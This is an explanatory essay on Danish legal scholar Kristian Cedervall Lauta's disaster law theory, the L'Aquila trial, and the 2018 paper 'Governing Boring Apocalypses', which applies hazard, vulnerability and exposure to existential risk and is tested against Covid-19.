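# Kristian Cedervall Lauta on disaster law and "boring apocalypses"

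## Who is Kristian Cedervall Lauta, and what does he say causes disasters?

Kristian Cedervall Lauta is a Danish legal scholar who works on disaster law, the law on preventing disasters, responding to them, and assigning responsibility and compensation afterwards. His main book, *Disaster Law* (Routledge, 2014), traces how people stopped blaming God or nature for disasters such as earthquakes and floods and began to look at weak buildings, poor planning and careless officials, and how that change affects the law. In 2018, he and two co-authors, Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas, applied this thinking to threats to humanity as a whole in the paper "Governing Boring Apocalypses".

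Lauta earned his law degree at the University of Copenhagen in 2008 and his PhD there in 2012. He became an assistant professor in its law faculty in 2013, an associate professor in 2016 and a professor in 2019, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Prorector Kristian Cedervall Lauta*. In 2017 he was a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which researches threats to human survival, and he has taught a course at Copenhagen called "Existential Risks and the Law", according to the University of Copenhagen's *Kristian Cedervall Lauta*. Since June 2022 he has been prorector for education, one of four people who run the university day to day. His term lasts until June 2027 and can be extended by three years. The University of Copenhagen's *Rector David Dreyer Lassen* still listed him in the post in August 2026.

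### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A hazard is an external source of peril, such as an earthquake or a pathogen. A vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes them more likely to fail under pressure. Exposure means the points at which the hazard can reach the vulnerability. In an earthquake, the tremors are the hazard, the buildings that cannot withstand shaking are the vulnerability, and the exposure arises because those buildings stand in an earthquake zone. A disaster needs all three. Because the law cannot prevent earthquakes, it has to work mostly on vulnerability and exposure, through building codes, planning rules and inspections.

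W. John Hopkins (2017), in a review also titled *Disaster Law*, found one example in Lauta's book memorable. In the Chilean desert, 0.2 millimetres of rain caused a disaster. Denmark gets that much in two hours on an average winter's day. The rainfall was trivial, but it became a disaster because nobody had built the place for rain.

Even most very large disasters are not existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An earthquake that levels a city does not meet that definition, because the rest of humanity survives and can rebuild.

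### The argument of *Disaster Law*

Lauta starts with how explanations of disasters have changed, then turns to the law. For most of history, people believed God caused floods and earthquakes. In a companion article, *New Fault Lines?* (2014), Lauta notes that scholars often treat the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 as the turning point. Enlightenment writers such as Voltaire came to attribute such events to an indifferent nature. This view removed the divine purpose from disasters but left them just as far outside human control.

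Soon after the Lisbon earthquake, Rousseau already blamed the city's people for their own misfortune, because they had crowded together in tall buildings. Lauta acknowledges this but answers that such claims were not yet common among researchers or disaster victims. He also concedes that his history is rough and that the different ideas have always coexisted in pockets. His claim is about which explanation prevails, so a few early dissenters do not refute it.

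Explanations of disaster then shifted from nature to society. Modern disaster research began in American sociology around the 1920s, and later researchers traced disasters to social structures, the built environment and cultural habits that existed beforehand. Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005, is the strongest public example of this view. Lauta writes that people widely attributed the destruction to "imprudent planning, horrible engineering, and discriminatory management". The hurricane also led to more than a million legal claims.

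The third step turns those claims into a legal argument. Lauta takes it from the political philosopher Judith Shklar, whose book *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) distinguishes misfortune, which people must endure, from injustice, for which somebody must answer. Shklar argues that societies draw the line between the two, and move it. When a school collapses in an earthquake, the parents have suffered an injustice rather than a misfortune if it fell because officials tolerated bad concrete. After the 2008 earthquake in China, which killed nearly 70,000 people, the artist Ai Weiwei ran an unauthorised inquiry that named 5,385 dead children, many of whom had been in badly built schools. Lauta reads the project as an accusation against the authorities.

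If a disaster could have been prevented, then, someone had a duty to prevent it and can be blamed for failing. The long-standing "act of God" defence excuses a defendant when an overwhelming natural event caused the harm, and Lauta cites several articles on how poorly it now fits. The title of one argues that neither Hurricane Katrina nor Noah's flood would qualify. He also discusses two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* and *Budayeva v. Russia*, which bear on what a state owes its people before and after a disaster. Lauta borrows Shklar's distinction between misfortune and injustice, but he doesn't fully share her doubt that law could keep up as the line between them shifts.

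The last step in Lauta's argument concerns the state of emergency. Traditionally, he argues, law divided the world into normal times and emergencies, and in an emergency ordinary rules and rights gave way to exceptions justified by necessity. The best-known theorist of this division is the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. The division is much harder to defend when a disaster grows out of building permits, drainage budgets and warning systems, which are the daily business of government, than when it comes from outside society. In Lauta's account, the clear line between normal times and emergencies then breaks down, and disaster management becomes one more field of public law, with rules, duties and courts. Hopkins explains that Lauta separates natural disasters from war on the same ground, because in war the blame lies with an outside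 enemy, whereas after an earthquake society has to look for it at home.

It is less clear how far this last step describes the world and how far it recommends something. The book shows a growing body of disaster rules in the European Union, the Nordic countries and beyond, but Hopkins calls them a patchwork and says Lauta himself identifies their limits, particularly at the international level. Hopkins also gives a counterexample from his home country, New Zealand, where he writes that emergency management still relies on the idea of the exception and the Canterbury Earthquake Recovery Act lends it only a "thin veneer of legality". A country can evidently accept that bad buildings kill people and still use exceptional powers when those buildings collapse.

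### The L'Aquila trial

The case Lauta has followed most closely began in April 2009, when an earthquake destroyed much of the medieval town of L'Aquila in central Italy and killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and one public official with manslaughter. The seven had taken part in the work of Italy's National Commission for Major Risks, which advises the civil protection service, and had reassured the public about its safety shortly before the earthquake. In October 2012 the court of first instance sentenced each of them to six years in prison, banned them from public office for life, and ordered each to pay €450,000 in compensation to the victims.

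Many scientists were appalled, and more than 5,000 signed a petition for the seven. Newspapers compared the trial to the Inquisition's case against Galileo, since nobody can predict an earthquake. Alemanno and Lauta (2014) rejected that comparison in *The L'Aquila Seven*. They read the case as one of professional neglect and failed risk communication, not of failure to predict the earthquake. In their view, the court held the seven responsible for not telling people that a small risk of a major earthquake remained, which they knew, and for not recognizing that the risk was larger than the commission had judged, which leading seismologists should have known. The court also expected the experts to estimate the damage an earthquake could do in that town and to communicate it.

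Lauta's theory relies heavily on this distinction. According to Hopkins, the book's central idea is that disasters remain unforeseeable and that legal systems must plan for this. The L'Aquila judgment offers an answer to how anyone can be to blame for an unforeseeable disaster. Nobody could have known when the hazard would strike, but the state of the town's buildings and the content of a public statement were knowable. The prosecution still faced a hard problem of causation, because it had to connect the reassurances to the victims' decisions to stay in their homes.

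Alemanno and Lauta were writing while an appeal was pending. *Scientists and Legal Accountability* reports that the appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014. Lauta told Lykkegaard (2017), in *Disaster research*, that only the official among the seven ended up with a sentence.

The acquittals somewhat weaken the case as an example. Lauta had presented the 2012 judgment as typical of a wider development, in which a legal process follows a disaster as it would any other event with grave consequences, to identify mistakes and punish them if necessary. That claim still partly holds, because an acquittal is also the result of a legal process, and an official was still held to account. But it is now a claim about how often disasters end up in court, and L'Aquila no longer shows that courts will readily convict scientists who advise a government. *Scientists and Legal Accountability*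 describes the trial as the first criminal trial of regulatory scientists in contemporary history, which is also hard to reconcile with Lauta's view that it was not extraordinary.

His other examples vary in strength. Chilean prosecutors charged officials with manslaughter for not sounding the tsunami alarm after the 2010 earthquake, which is a close parallel. The cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, the Mont Blanc tunnel fire and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig are weaker examples, because ships, tunnels and rigs have always had operators whom a court could blame without a new idea of disaster. In places, the law has also moved towards less liability. Alemanno and Lauta themselves mention that Louisiana adopted laws granting immunity after a controversy over the treatment of patients during the evacuation of a New Orleans hospital in Hurricane Katrina.

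They also see a drawback in the development they welcome. If the law makes experts answerable for disasters, the authorities will rely on expert advice for everything, and ordinary people will stop trusting what they know. In L'Aquila, they write, the population had become entirely dependent on the scientists. They want a liability system that punishes neglect and still encourages people to use their own judgment, though they leave its design to further research. In *New Fault Lines?*, Lauta acknowledges a related worry among many disaster researchers, that searching for culprits hinders learning because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

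### Reviews and later work

At least two law journals reviewed *Disaster Law*. Da Costa (2016) reviewed it for the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, under the title *Disaster Law by Kristian Cedervall Lauta*. Lauta became the journal's senior editor for disaster law that same year, according to his University of Copenhagen CV. Hopkins, a law professor at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reviewed the book for the *Canterbury Law Review* in January 2017. He was critical of what he calls the "slipshod" approach to recovery after the earthquakes in his own city.

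Hopkins is mostly enthusiastic. He says legal scholars had until then written practical studies of particular problems, and that Lauta gave the field the theory of its own that it lacked. He praises the challenge to Schmitt, and he thinks lawyers needed the chapter on the concept of disaster, because many of them still regard disasters as "natural" long after other disaster scholars gave up the idea. He objects mildly that the chapter on responsibility and liability seems somewhat disconnected from the earlier chapters, and that the conclusion would be better if Lauta had chosen more clearly between a risk-based approach and a theoretical one.

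In *Disasters and Responsibility*, Lauta (2018) argues that legal conflict after a disaster is inevitable because people have changed their minds about what a disaster is. He finds that all such cases involve serious losses and complex causes, both of which courts handle well. Courts have trouble with what he calls "tricky normative distinctions", where a judge has to decide what was nature and what was culture, or where scientific uncertainty ends and misconduct begins. The L'Aquila case depended on the second distinction, and two Italian courts decided it differently on the same facts. Lauta's 2018 position is more cautious than his 2014 one and fits the outcome of the case better.

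Lauta's essay *Dysfunction and Disruption* (2017) uses a standard definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and describes disasters as "events or processes" that cause death and destruction. Including processes matters because a process may have no single moment at which anyone would declare an emergency. The essay also cites the Cambridge centre that Lauta visited that year and Bostrom's group at Oxford, so by then he was already reading about disasters that could affect all of humanity.

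*Rights and disasters* (Lauta, 2024) revises a handbook chapter first titled "human rights and 'natural' disasters". The inverted commas were there to make the point that disasters are not natural. By 2024 Lauta thought this was a well-established truth, so he dropped the word "natural". He also dropped "human", suggesting that rights may no longer belong to humans alone.

In the interview with Lykkegaard, Lauta complained that after every disaster, legislators pass a law to match it, and prepare for a hurricane of the same strength from the same direction. He called this "meaningless" and asked for more general changes. His complaint follows from the theory, because a weakness revealed by one hazard will often leave people vulnerable to others. Strict rules also have to be enforced. Lauta described how another Italian earthquake had revealed corruption in the construction industry, where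 companies could bribe the authorities not to supervise their building projects. The vulnerability there lay in the inspections, so a stricter building code would not have removed it.

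## What does "Governing Boring Apocalypses" argue?

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* began as a talk at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held in 2016. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) published it in a special issue of the journal *Futures* edited by Adrian Currie. An open-access version is a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024).

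"Governing Boring Apocalypses" argues that an existential outcome does not require an existential hazard, meaning one large enough to cause that outcome by itself. Liu and colleagues accept Bostrom's definition of an existential outcome, but they object that researchers had studied too narrow a range of routes to it, mostly single catastrophes that would end humanity directly and fairly quickly. They think the same outcome could also come slowly or indirectly, when lesser shocks hit weak and exposed societies, and they call this a "boring apocalypse". They offer their approach as a complement to the study of great hazards and say explicitly that the field is not looking in the wrong places.

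The first half of the thesis is true by definition. The second half needs only one plausible route, but "Governing Boring Apocalypses" goes further and suggests that the boring routes may be more likely. The paper gives no probabilities, so this suggestion depends on the mechanisms it describes and the historical cases it cites.

### The formula

Liu and colleagues express the idea like this:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

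The formula comes from disaster studies, and "Governing Boring Apocalypses" cites *At Risk* (2003), by Wisner and colleagues, as a source for it. A simpler version, which *Risk and vulnerability assessment* calls the conventional risk equation, multiplies hazard by vulnerability alone. Including exposure as a separate term gives governments another thing they can try to reduce.

The word "existential" can then attach to any of the three terms:

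- Existential hazard × vulnerability × exposure
- Hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure
- Hazard × vulnerability × existential exposure

The top line describes the catastrophes the field already studied. Liu and colleagues concede that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. One example is a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes our part of space uninhabitable. No building code or evacuation plan would help, so people can only try to prevent the hazard.

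In the other two lines, the hazard is ordinary and the danger comes from the state of society. Even a very fragile system needs a hazard as a trigger, but the trigger can be a single event that nobody notices or many small ones.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" notes in a footnote that the formula expresses how several variables relate and is "not a mathematically valid equation". Invented numbers can still illustrate the effect of multiplying the terms. Suppose a hazard has a 0.2 chance of striking, a society has a 0.5 chance of failing if the hazard reaches it, and the hazard has a 0.5 chance of reaching it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If governments halve the hazard to 0.1 but vulnerability doubles to 1 in the meantime, the risk is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, which is still 0.05.

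Liu and colleagues warn that safety of this kind may be merely "symbolic". People would believe they had dealt with the danger when they had in fact become more fragile. Defeating a global pandemic or preventing nuclear war would be hollow, they write, if social strife or the collapse of ecosystems ruined humanity a few decades later.

The toy case depends on vulnerability rising, though. If it had stayed at 0.5, halving the hazard would have halved the risk to 0.025. The paper's reason for concern is that a simple technical remedy, such as more capacity to make vaccines, can give politicians an excuse to put off harder and more expensive changes. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't document a case in which it happened. The warning is stronger where several routes lead to the same outcome, because closing one leaves the others open even if vulnerability stays the same.

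Formulas of this type have caused problems when people treated them as literal equations. The US Department of Homeland Security used one for terrorism, calculating risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on it can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most. One problem is that simply multiplying the terms ignores correlations between them. For instance, poor households may live both in weak houses and on land that floods. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes risk only as "a function of" the three factors, as a way of breaking it into parts. Judging by their footnote, Liu and colleagues seem to intend only this.

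"Governing Boring Apocalypses" also doesn't specify whether the hazard term stands for the size of a hazard or its likelihood. The idea of a boring apocalypse makes sense only if the term stands for likelihood. Small shocks are so common that the term is then close to 1, and the risk depends almost entirely on vulnerability and exposure. If the term stands for size, a small hazard makes the whole product small, which is the opposite of what the paper argues.

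### Four classes of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about. *Ontological* vulnerabilities come with being human at this place and time. People need an almost continuous supply of food, water and air, for example, so a long winter after a huge volcanic eruption would threaten them more than it would threaten a hardier species. Law can do very little about these vulnerabilities. The authors mainly want to keep the class small by limiting it to weaknesses that nobody can yet fix.

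The other three classes correspond to ideas from law. A *passive* vulnerability results from omission, a failure to act. The paper's example is asteroid defence, because by its account the technology existed but nobody had deployed it. An *active* vulnerability results from negligence, acting without proper care to prevent foreseeable harm. For example, countries have built centralised electricity grids to much the same design, so a solar flare could do great damage. An *intentional* vulnerability is one that somebody knowingly maintains for a purpose.

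"Governing Boring Apocalypses" uses nuclear strategy as its main example of intention. The United States centralises the authority to launch its missiles and keeps them ready to fire on warning of an attack, although the warning systems can fail. This raises the chance of an accidental war, but the paper argues that the danger is part of the design. It quotes the theorist Kenneth Boulding's observation that if deterrence were really stable "it would cease to deter". It also cites a 1995 document in which US Strategic Command saw a benefit in letting adversaries think that some elements on the American side might be out of control.

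This classification continues Lauta's earlier work on blame. Ontological vulnerability is close to what Shklar called misfortune, while the other three classes cover weaknesses that someone might be held responsible for. Liu and colleagues therefore expect law and policy to be more useful as vulnerabilities move from the ontological class towards the intentional one.

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" further divides the passive and active classes into three kinds of vulnerability. *Built* vulnerabilities lie in infrastructure and technical defences, *institutional* ones in top-down direction and coordination, and *cultural* ones in the public's habits and attitudes.

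| | Passive (omission) | Active (negligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Built | No warning system for supervolcanoes | Security flaws in computer chips used all over the world |
| Institutional | No effective global body for managing crises | Perverse incentives that block cooperation on known risks |
| Cultural | A public that dismisses disaster scenarios as science fiction | Greeting customs that help a disease to spread |

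Most of these examples get only a line or two in the paper, and some are easier to support than others. "Governing Boring Apocalypses" repeatedly mentions the world's dependence on a few staple crops, which a single engineered plant disease could attack. Figures in *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse (Kemp, 2025), support this example. Wheat, rice and maize provide about two-thirds of the world's food energy, and wheat alone provides about a fifth. By contrast, the paper says little about how much a greeting custom could add to the risk of extinction.

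The legal labels in the table can overlap. Omission describes what a person failed to do, while negligence and intention describe how far the person was at fault, so one failure can be both an omission and negligent. In Alemanno and Lauta's reading of the L'Aquila judgment, the experts' neglect consisted partly in something they did not say.

Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability is thin, and suggest that recklessness may mark it. Their active example is a failure to coordinate against a known risk such as climate change, and their passive example is an unwillingness to fund research into unidentified risks. Both are failures to act, but they differ in what the people responsible knew. This overlap does little harm to a researcher who wants a checklist of neglected problems, but a court or legislature would need sharper definitions to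 assign responsibility using these classes.

### Exposure of society and of nature

Liu and colleagues use the same four classes for exposure, but rename the passive class "indirect" and the active class "direct". They also distinguish exposures by what a hazard reaches first. Exposure of society concerns the institutions and systems that people have built. If shared infrastructure such as the internet or the energy market failed, the damage could spread through every society that relied on it. Exposure of nature concerns the environment that supports those societies. Overfishing and deforestation may hardly affect most people in the short run, but together with a growing population they could limit human development in the long run.

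Their fullest example of intentional exposure is New Orleans, which lies on the Mississippi between the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Pontchartrain. After Hurricane Katrina, some people argued that it would be most reasonable to abandon the city permanently. The US government instead gave residents incentives to return and spent billions on rebuilding, knowing, the authors write, that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. They mention Tehran, Kathmandu, San Francisco and Port-au-Prince as other places where people stay despite a known danger, for legitimate reasons of culture, history, identity or economy. They don't criticise these choices, but use them to show that societies often decide on grounds other than survival, which they think holds at any level of government.

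The example is persuasive about cities but harder to extend to humanity. Someone who moves back to New Orleans has some say over the risk and can leave again, but nobody can leave the planet, and a few people can expose everyone else to danger. "Governing Boring Apocalypses" includes an example of this, the private attempts to send messages to extraterrestrial civilisations, which would endanger all of humanity if the recipients were hostile and powerful. Risks that some people impose on others call for different rules from those that suit a city whose residents want to stay.

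New Orleans is also an awkward example of intentional exposure, which "Governing Boring Apocalypses" defines as exposure that social arrangements impose "precisely for that purpose". People rebuilt the city because it was their home, and they accepted the danger as a side effect. By the paper's own definitions, the city fits better under direct exposure, where the arrangements serve some other purpose. Nuclear deterrence is a better example of intentional exposure because the danger is meant to frighten the adversary.

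Asteroids raise a similar problem. "Governing Boring Apocalypses" treats exposure to them as ontological because overcoming it would require more than present technology allows, yet it calls the lack of an asteroid defence a passive vulnerability because the technology exists. It does acknowledge that the technological threshold can move. Climate change appears as one of the field's familiar hazards, as a failure of institutions and as an exposure of nature. Each description is reasonable and suggests a different policy, but anyone adding up the risks in the paper's tables would count some of them more than once.

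### The argument from past collapses

Since humanity has never suffered an existential outcome, Liu and colleagues look to civilisations that fell, relying on three popular authors. They take from Jared Diamond's *Collapse* the idea that a collapse can be slow and emerge from complex interactions. Niall Ferguson, by contrast, describes complex systems that seem stable until a slight disturbance makes them collapse. Ronald Wright also argues that civilisations often fall suddenly, because once they make full demands on their environment, natural fluctuations can bring them down.

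Ferguson states the disagreement in *America, the fragile empire* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), where he asks whether collapse might come "suddenly, like a thief in the night" rather than over centuries. His main example is the Soviet Union, which lost its hold on central and eastern Europe less than five years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, then broke up in 1991.

Liu and colleagues use both accounts. They write early on that "historically civilisational collapses are boring", and later adopt Ferguson's view as a summary of their own. The two are compatible if "boring" describes the slow build-up of weaknesses and the ordinary trigger, not necessarily the speed of the collapse. If Ferguson is right, governments may get little warning and would have to reduce vulnerabilities while everything still appears to work.

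A larger difficulty is that none of these collapses ended humanity, and most did not even end the society concerned. A summary of *Collapse* (2005) notes that a definition of collapse that required everyone to die would exclude most recognised cases. Everyone may have died in Norse Greenland and on Henderson Island. Kemp calls historical collapses "neither uniform nor apocalyptic". The Western Roman Empire fell, but the eastern half lasted another millennium. About 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Incas. Some collapses helped the survivors. In the decade after the Somali state collapsed in 1991, infant mortality dropped by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent.

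There are also problems with using Diamond's cases as evidence about the modern world. Kemp counts five historical collapses in the book, four of them in small, isolated communities. Easter Island, the best known, may not have collapsed as Diamond describes, with deforestation followed by famine, war and the death of most of the population in the 1600s. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this account with the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains dated from after the supposed collapse. A fall to a tenth or a fifth of the earlier population should have left a trace in their DNA. The researchers compared the genomes with simulated populations and rejected a severe crash in the 1600s.

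An earlier analysis of radiocarbon dates, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, also found no support for a collapse before Europeans arrived, though it had too few dates to settle how much deforestation mattered. The catastrophe on record came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. After a smallpox outbreak, only about 110 were left. The island was deforested, but it is now a poor example of a society that destroyed itself through slow mismanagement.

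Liu and colleagues answer the objection that past collapses were survivable by arguing that civilisations were once separate but have now merged into one, so factors that once ruined a single society could ruin all of them. Kemp also expects a future collapse to be worse than earlier ones, because states now have nuclear weapons and a larger share of people live in cities, which collapses have tended to hit harder. Around 90 per cent of people under the Roman Empire farmed in the countryside, whereas more than half of the world's population now lives in cities.

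These are good reasons to expect a modern collapse to kill more people, but they don't show that it would be existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, agrees that catastrophes can compound each other. A world recovering from nuclear war, for instance, might be unable to divert an asteroid. He still calls total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats in combination. A boring apocalypse could more plausibly meet the other half of Bostrom's definition, a permanent and drastic loss of potential. The authors would have to show that a global collapse could permanently prevent recovery, but the histories they cite include many people who recovered or carried on under new rulers.

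### The case for law and adaptation

Liu and colleagues use mitigation to mean reducing or averting a hazard, and adaptation to mean making society less susceptible to it. If only an overwhelming hazard can cause an apocalypse, adaptation looks pointless, or at best useful to the survivors. If ordinary shocks can start one, it makes sense to adapt in advance as well as mitigate. Liu and colleagues mention two measures that would make an eruption less deadly without preventing it: research into foods that people could produce during a volcanic winter, and refuges where some people could survive a global catastrophe.

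"Governing Boring Apocalypses" sees a role for lawyers because weak institutions and dangerous patterns of dependence are social problems, which societies deal with through rights, responsibilities and rules. It calls for legal scholars to work on an equal footing with technical experts and philosophers. Perhaps its most practical argument is that better governance would also help with smaller disasters. A government that diversifies its food supply or wins back public trust benefits even if the existential danger was remote. Such measures would also answer Lauta's complaint about laws that prepare only for a repeat of the last hurricane.

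Liu and colleagues say little about what the law should contain. They propose no particular treaty, statute or agency, and they don't rank the vulnerabilities by urgency or by the cost of fixing them. They also admit that their approach brings the familiar failings of societies and institutions into the study of existential risk. They criticise some existing proposals for being too optimistic about institutions, but their own programme has the same weakness, because it relies on institutions to repair defects that may exist in those same institutions.

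"Governing Boring Apocalypses" also warns that a cure can cause new harm, which it calls "iatrogenesis", a term borrowed from medicine. One example, which it also classes as an active vulnerability, is a future project to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The project might reduce the damage from climate change, but the world would then depend on the spraying, and the project could backfire badly if a war or an economic crisis interrupted it.

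Finally, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their wider view adds complexity, which makes responses harder to frame. A health ministry can order a vaccine factory and check whether a contractor has built it. It is much less clear what the ministry should order to reduce "cultural vulnerability", or how it would know whether it had succeeded. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of the wider view justify the extra difficulty.

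## Did Covid-19 and later research support the argument?

Less than two years after "Governing Boring Apocalypses" came out, Liu, Lauta and Maas had a chance to test their model against Covid-19. Their article *Apocalypse Now?*, published in the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies* in December 2020, examined the pandemic as a case for the study of existential risk.

According to the abstract, the authors draw three lessons. They consider why international law, international institutions and other actors may have fallen short, and how well such institutions would cope with an existential risk. They use the pandemic to "test and refine" the 2018 model of how hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures combine to cause or worsen a disaster. They also sketch possible futures for the study and governance of existential risk. The abstract doesn't include their explanations for the institutional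 failures or their changes to the model.

In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Kemp and Rhodes counted only a handful of studies on whether international law or the United Nations is fit to deal with existential or global catastrophic risks. Researchers often define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, quote Kemp and Rhodes's finding that international law covers several of the hazards "but usually inadequately", because institutions often have no clear way to enforce the rules. This finding, which is separate from the evidence on Covid-19, supports the lawyers' premise that institutions are weak.

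### What the pandemic can show

The pandemic fits the 2018 model well in one respect, because governments knew that something like it could happen. The World Bank had called a future pandemic inevitable, and the British government's risk register rated the danger as high. *Lessons from COVID-19*, from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Lauta visited in 2017, recounts that training exercises in various countries had revealed large gaps in preparation and that governments often did nothing about them. Under the 2018 model, these gaps were vulnerabilities caused by omission or negligence. In Lauta's earlier terms, deaths that better preparation would have prevented were an injustice rather than a misfortune.

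Liu and colleagues had also listed several of the relevant weaknesses in 2018, including commercial travel networks that carry disease, distrust of governments and public media that undermines the response to a disaster, and the lack of an effective global body for managing crises. They deserve some credit for this, but their table of vulnerabilities has more than two dozen entries, so a few would probably have matched almost any large disaster.

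The pandemic was also far too small to be an existential catastrophe. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a report for the UN's disaster office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) put the deaths at 6 to 20 million, or around 0.1 per cent of humanity. They calculate that a global catastrophe would have to be at least 100 times larger, though with 20 million deaths the factor is nearer 40. Even the 1918 influenza, on the highest estimate, killed only 100 million people, or 5.4 per cent of the world's population, according to Sundaram and Mani.

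Covid-19 therefore tests only the claim that weak institutions make a hazard deadlier, which disaster researchers already accepted. It can't test the more controversial claim that ordinary shocks could ruin humanity for good, and some people who study such risks took encouragement from the pandemic. CSER's *COVID-19 project update 2 May 2020* (2020) said that the pandemic did not threaten extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The centre's researchers said they wanted to "assert our resilience", although they also thought the pandemic had exposed a lack of preparation for many other catastrophes.

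A deadlier virus might have done much more damage through the same weaknesses, but that is a thought experiment. Covid-19 itself is weak evidence for the model because it is a single pandemic, interpreted in its first year by the people who designed the model. A better test would rate countries on their vulnerabilities before a pandemic and then check whether the more vulnerable ones lost more people, allowing for how early the virus reached them. If they did not, that would count against the model.

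Vaccines are an awkward case for the model because they can be both a technical remedy and a way to reduce vulnerability. Liu and colleagues had treated vaccine production as a technical remedy, perhaps indispensable but liable to distract politicians from deeper reforms. Yet by their own definitions a vaccine is also a form of adaptation, because it makes people less susceptible to a virus that continues to circulate.

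The pandemic also bears on Lauta's older claim that the law no longer draws a clear line between normal times and emergencies. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, report that governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before. This makes Lauta's claim look weaker as a description of how states behave, but it has some support as a recommendation. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't prove that the powers caused the additional deaths, since governments may use them more when a disaster is going badly in ways that the data don't capture.

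### Who took up the approach

SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, who edited the anthology that reprinted the 2018 paper, introduce it as an early sketch of a "now widely adopted approach". Citation counts suggest a slower start. Cremer and Kemp found that other authors had cited the paper 24 times by May 2021, compared with 1,046 times for two of Bostrom's papers combined. They call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were older, from 2002 and 2013. Even so, the 2018 paper had averaged about eight citations a year, while each of Bostrom's had averaged nearly 40.

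Sundaram and Mani call the 2018 framing influential and cite as examples a 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change by Kemp and colleagues and a 2021 paper on volcanoes by Mani and colleagues. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also built on it in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

The volcano study best shows how the approach can change what researchers look for. People concerned about volcanoes had mostly focused on supereruptions. Mani and her colleagues instead looked for places where volcanoes are close to several globally important systems, such as shipping lanes and submarine cables. They called these places "pinch points" and argued that a smaller eruption there could cause failures around the world. Liu and colleagues had this kind of risk in mind, in which a lesser hazard becomes dangerous because of where people have put infrastructure. But this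 is still a scenario, and humanity could survive the global catastrophe it describes.

Researchers seem to have adopted the general idea more than the detailed classification. When Sundaram and Mani summarise the 2018 paper, they reduce its formula to hazard times vulnerability, leaving out exposure. They also don't mention the distinction between omission, negligence and intention, the lawyers' most original contribution. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, likewise cite the 2018 paper for the general point that researchers should split risk into its components, as disaster researchers do.

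The UN report by Stauffer and colleagues uses the same three factors as "Governing Boring Apocalypses", but takes them from the UN's own terminology for disaster risk. Its endnotes include *Apocalypse Now?* but not "Governing Boring Apocalypses". The most likely explanation is that both groups drew on disaster studies, where the three factors were already standard.

The report's findings still fit the argument. Stauffer and colleagues started with 302 hazards catalogued by the UN office and the International Science Council. Using a literature review, expert consultations and 254 survey responses, they identified ten hazards that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The list includes nuclear weapons and deadly pandemics, but also resistance to antibiotics and other antimicrobial drugs, harmful algal blooms and infrastructure disruption, which don't look much like the end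 of the world. They treat climate change and AI separately, as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. The list records what experts consider possible, so it can't show that any of the ten would actually cause such a catastrophe.

Much of the evidence of adoption also comes from a small group of connected researchers. Sundaram and Mani may well be right, but they aren't outsiders. They work at the Cambridge centre, which organised the conference where the 2018 paper began. Both co-wrote the UN report, and they thank Maas for his help with their review.

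Cremer and Kemp criticize the field more harshly, and their criticism largely agrees with the 2018 paper. They object to studying a few great hazards one at a time, and write that a field looking for a single hazard to kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They want researchers to ask how hazards interact with vulnerabilities, exposures and people's responses, which can also cause harm. But they mention the 2018 paper only briefly, as one of a few alternative frameworks that are much less known and used than Bostrom's. These alternatives, they add, don't offer a new definition of existential risk.

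More recent work goes beyond the three-term formula. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2025 framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues that adds amplification, by which an initial shock grows, and latent risk, which people create now but which becomes active only if the world changes in certain ways. For instance, a shelter's dependence on imported fuel would become a problem only if trade stopped. The framework also allows hazards to arise within the global system. Liu and colleagues defined a hazard as an external source of peril, which fits an asteroid better than a war or a financial crash.

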